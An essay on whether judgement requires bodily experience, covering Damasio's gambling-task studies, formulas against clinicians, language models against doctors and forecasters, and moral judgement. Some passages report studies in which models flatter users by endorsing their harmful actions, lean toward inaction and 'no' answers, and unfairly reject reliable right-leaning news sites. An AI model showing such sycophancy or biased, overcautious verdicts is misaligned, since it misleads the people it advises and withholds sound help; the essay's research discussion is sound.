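The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made the best-known experimental argument that good decisions depend on the body. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. They still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about money, work and friends. Damasio proposed that when healthy people consider an option that has gone badly before, their bodies react slightly, for example by sweating, and the reaction steers them away from the option before they have thought it through. He called these reactions somatic markers and believed his patients had lost them.

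Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this with a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw about 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but some also carry losses, which total $1,250 per ten cards, so the player loses $250 on every ten. In the other two, every card pays only $50, but the losses total $250 per ten cards, so the player gains $250.

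A 1997 study tested ten healthy people and six patients. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to reach for one. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after they had worked out which ones were bad.

Other researchers have questioned most of this. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better, so their bodily reactions may not have come before conscious knowledge. Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, so sweating may reflect how much money is involved rather than which choice is bad. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks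 begin with a run of wins. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage played normally, which suggests that their difficulty was in changing their minds. Heims and colleagues found that people whose nervous systems had largely stopped producing such bodily reactions also played well.

Even if the original finding had held up, we couldn't conclude much about machines from it. A log of the draws contains everything a player can learn about the decks. A program with no body could keep a running average for each deck and would soon settle on the good ones. If people do this partly through bodily signals such as sweating, those signals serve the same purpose as the running average. Bodily signals may matter more in ordinary life, where nobody has narrowed the choice to four decks and a person first has to decide what to think about.

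Damasio has since made a broader claim about AI with Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), they argue that models need an equivalent of internal bodily states, such as hunger and temperature, which a living creature has to keep within narrow limits. As an example of what models lack, they describe one that mistook a slightly rotated dot pattern of a human figure for a constellation. They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better on such patterns than Gemini 2.0, though small rotations could still confuse it. The newer version improved without having a body, so the example only weakly supports their proposal. They did not test whether a model with internal states would make better decisions.

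### Evidence and assertion in the seven differences

Quattrociocchi and colleagues report no new experiments, and the support they cite for their seven differences is much stronger for some than for others.

| Stage | Claimed difference | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from what they perceive, models from text | Models usually recognise sarcasm and tone less well than people |
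| Parsing | People take in a situation, while models split text into pieces | Splitting can mangle a prefix that signals negation |
| Experience | People have memories and a sense of how objects and minds work | Models fail some tests of intuitive physics and of tracking beliefs |
| Motivation | People have goals and feelings | Training on feedback has produced some strange moral verdicts |
| Causality | People reason from causes, models from correlations | Models do worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causes |
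| Metacognition | People notice when they don't know | Models state falsehoods confidently |
| Value | People's judgements express commitments and have consequences for them | Description only |

The failures in the table are real, but each was found in particular models at a particular time. They can't establish that models reason only from correlations, just as failing a physics exam doesn't show that a student has no idea of cause and effect. A failure also doesn't always have the cause the theory proposes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention that software may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", but that alone doesn't show that a model misunderstands the word.

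Their boldest claim is that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot withhold judgement. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had tested something close to this in 2022 by asking large models how likely their own answers were to be right. The estimates were fairly accurate on familiar kinds of question but less reliable on new kinds of task. So models have at least a limited ability to tell when they are likely to be wrong. A model always has to produce some text, but it can withhold judgement by writing "I don't know".

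In *Decoding AI Judgment*, the same research group (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news sites' home pages and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed criteria. The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled a third of them unreliable. Loru and colleagues suggest one reason is that NewsGuard also considers things like a site's corrections policy, which the home page may not show. The models lacked this documentary information, but anyone could have added it to the prompt.

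*Epistemological Fault Lines* is mainly concerned with the people who use the models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for the feeling of knowing something when nobody has done the work of judging it. This could be a serious problem even if the answers were usually right. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it, which sets a person who has colleagues, instruments, archives and institutions to correct her against a model that has none of these. People on their own also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence, and science is reliable largely because other people check the work. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope doesn't perceive anything either, yet astronomers can hardly do without one. Their reply leaves open how well a model judges, but it does show that listing what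 a model lacks internally can't settle whether people should use it.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can study the file, perhaps talk to the prisoner, and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few written facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the clinician or better.

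William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

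That last result is a problem for Reliance, because an interview supplies much of what a file leaves out. The interview may provide useful information, but the clinician also notices things, such as a firm handshake or a resemblance to a former patient, that barely help predict what will happen and are hard to ignore.

Another advantage of formulas is consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from patients' written personality-test scores, and fitted a formula to imitate each clinician. The formula usually diagnosed better than the clinician it imitated, because it didn't copy the clinician's random errors. A language model trained on human judgements might improve on them for the same reason, though mistakes that everyone makes would remain.

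These studies have limits. Robyn Dawes, a strong defender of formulas, stressed that people are needed to choose what to measure, and they often do the measuring too. If a nurse rates how ill a patient looks from 1 to 5, a formula may make better use of the rating than she does, but it can't produce the rating. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and is right most weeks. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included them.

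A language model has an advantage over Meehl's formula, because anyone can type "he has broken his leg" and the model will probably draw the right conclusion. But someone first has to notice the broken leg and realise that it matters.

### When experience can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions save lives. After trying for several years to work out where they disagreed, they reported in 2009 that they mostly agreed. Experience produces reliable intuition if the situation contains regular cues and the person has had long practice and good feedback to learn them from. Firefighters often have both. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

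One of their examples supports Reliance better than anything in the gambling task does. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified signs they had used. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

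A model trained on the medical literature of the time would have missed those signs. The nurses had learned them by watching babies and finding out later which ones were ill. After the interviews, the signs were on paper, so a nurse who had never seen an infected baby could read about them. The knowledge had to be discovered through first-hand experience, but much of it could then be passed on in writing. Using it still required a person or an instrument to observe the baby.

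### Tests against doctors

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known recent comparison of a language model with doctors. It began as a preprint, and *Science* published a revised version in April 2026. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two specialists in internal medicine worked from the same records, so neither they nor the model saw the patients. The model and each specialist listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages. Two other doctors then scored the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could rarely guess.

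The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The figures cover the 76 patients in the published version and come from Mint's *AI is now outperforming human doctors in the emergency room diagnoses*.

| Stage | Model | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
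| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model was right about nine more patients on arrival than the better of the two doctors, and about two more on admission.

At every stage, the record already contained somebody's judgement. Brodeur and colleagues report that when a patient arrived, the model's information included a nurse's notes, a presumptive diagnosis and an urgency score, as well as measurements such as blood pressure. The next stage added a doctor's examination and reasoning, and the last added an assessment and a plan. The model and the two doctors all became more accurate as people wrote more. The experiment therefore shows that the model could get more out of a medical record than two doctors could, but not how it would compare with a doctor who had met the patient.

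Emergency doctors often condense a patient's history and present condition into a single sentence, which *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes as cognitively demanding. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers on the Boston study, says in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are very good at combining information once a doctor has selected it, and at collecting a patient's history in words. He thinks they are bad at the rest of the job, which includes examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice and phoning people who may know more. This is one expert's opinion, not a measurement. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (KIOS, 2026) reports that Rodman also doubts the model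 would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers described a test in which an AI system starts with a short summary of a difficult published case and must request further findings from another program. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of complex cases, and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that this was more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Diagnosing cases this way is a stronger result than choosing a diagnosis from a finished file, because deciding what to find out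 next is a large part of a doctor's judgement. But doctors had already examined and diagnosed these patients and written up their cases.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) went further by testing a system called AMIE in an ordinary clinic. AMIE questioned real patients with urgent complaints by text chat, without access to their health records or a clinician's summary of the case. Its possible diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. This is the most direct evidence against Reliance in medicine, though it comes from an early study designed mainly to test whether the system was safe and practical. AMIE also depended on patients to notice their symptoms and put them into words, which a baby with an infection can't do.

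Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 standard written cases. The models were weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and stronger at the final diagnosis and treatment. This may be because the possible diagnoses have to be listed before anyone has gathered the facts that narrow the choice.

Scoring may partly explain some of the models' largest leads over doctors. On five written cases about treatment decisions, the model's median score in the Boston study was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference material. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the physician allenlimd, argues that nobody can cleanly attribute this gap to the model's superiority. Answer length may complicate such comparisons. In Kenya, models gave better answers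 than clinicians on most measures, but *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that the models' answers were also much longer. That gave them room to mention more diagnoses and precautions, which a busy clinician may know but not write down.

### Forecasters and advice columnists

Forecasting is a fairer contest in one respect, since people and models both work mainly from reports, and their forecasts can later be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Giving 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for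 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between models and the best human forecasters may already have closed. The gap was evidence that those forecasters had better judgement, but little evidence that bodily experience was the reason, since neither a superforecaster in Ohio nor a model has first-hand experience of next year's wheat harvest in Ukraine.

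Moral advice can't be scored in this way. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The ratings show that people liked the advice, but not that it was right. Appiah and the model were also both limited to what the letters said. The letter writers had already decided which facts mattered and how to describe the other people involved.

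A good adviser allows for an account being one-sided. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' reported actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. So a model may accept a one-sided account too readily. It might correct for this by asking what the sister-in-law would say, which requires no lived experience of her.

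### Judging suffering without having suffered

A moral judgement usually depends on facts about who will be hurt and how badly. Some of these facts are harder to estimate without the relevant experience. People who can't feel pain underestimate injuries when the victim shows no reaction. In free association, models mention feelings less than people do. Either tendency could lead a judge to overlook a harm that nobody had described.

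If a judge has the facts right, does she also need to have suffered to know that suffering matters? Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, who typically feel little for other people. The offenders' verdicts were much like everyone else's. They evidently knew what most people consider wrong, but knowing it did not stop them from doing it. The result shows that a person can give the usual verdicts without much of the usual sympathy. But the offenders could all feel pain themselves, so the study leaves open whether a creature that had never suffered would judge as they did.

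Emotion does affect some verdicts. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Damasio and colleagues tested six patients with the kind of brain damage Damasio had studied. The patients agreed with other people on most questions, but were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, as in the dilemma of smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the families hiding with it. Whether their damaged emotions made them judge worse depends on the right answer to that dilemma, which moral philosophers dispute.

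A critic could reply that someone who has never suffered may give the usual verdict without seeing why it is right. This might matter when the usual verdict is wrong. For centuries many Europeans defended slavery, and a system trained on their books would probably have defended it too. But people who had themselves suffered greatly also defended it. The testimony of former slaves such as Frederick Douglass helped change people's minds, and most of them encountered it in print.

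Having no stake in the outcome can be an advantage. Courts disqualify a judge who owns shares in a company involved in the case. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith proposed that we judge our own conduct by imagining an impartial spectator, who sympathises with everyone involved but has nothing to gain. A machine might seem to meet the second condition easily, since it has no shares and no relatives.

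But a judge can be biased without having a stake in the outcome. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave realistic moral dilemmas to several language models and a sample of Americans. The models showed a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question, for instance from whether to carry on doing something to whether to stop. Cheung and colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a case in which models refused to accept harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one. In the study of news sites, the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models' training rewarded certain answers, which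 can distort a verdict much as self-interest does.

Giving machines a stake might not make them more moral. Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's need affected the other. They see this as a possible route to empathy, but the helping also looks a good deal like self-interest. Such an agent might have little reason to help anyone it wasn't linked to.

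### What people still have to supply

When outcomes arrive soon and often, people can decide whether to delegate to a system by measuring how well it does. If a system predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, the hospital can compare those predictions with the doctors' without settling whether the system really judges. These measurements can mislead, though. A bank finds out whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them, so it learns little about the people it turned down. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes matter, because a hospital that measures only survival won't learn whether its patients wanted the treatment.

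For other decisions, no later event shows who was right. A family choosing how a dying parent should spend her last weeks can't try both plans. Ratings from experts or the public would show only how many people agree with the advice. The advice then has to be judged more by its reasons, so someone needs to be able to question them and someone has to answer for the result. Cabitza and Colombo want organisations to arrange this deliberately, by making clear where an output came from, who may contest it and who is responsible. A model can help write the reasons, but it can't lose a licence for giving bad ones, as a professional can.

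Other decisions depend on perceiving the case at first hand, as with the newborn baby, but whoever perceives it need not make the decision. A nurse can report the baby's colour and a model can weigh it against everything else in the file, which is roughly how Dawes recommended using formulas. Rodman suggests using models as a second check that warns doctors when they may be going wrong. Such arrangements work only as well as the report the model receives. A nurse who doesn't know that a sign matters may leave it out, and the model can't request it if the sign is also missing from its training data.

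Another problem is when to overrule the machine. Meehl warned that clinicians find too many "broken leg" exceptions to a formula, and that they usually make the prediction worse when they depart from it. One sensible policy would be to overrule the system only for a fact that someone can name and the system didn't have, and to record that fact for next time. The nurses who couldn't yet explain what they saw would not meet this standard, although they were right. A feeling that something is wrong would be a poor reason to refuse somebody parole, but it is reason enough to order another blood test for a sick baby, because the test does little harm and a missed infection can kill.
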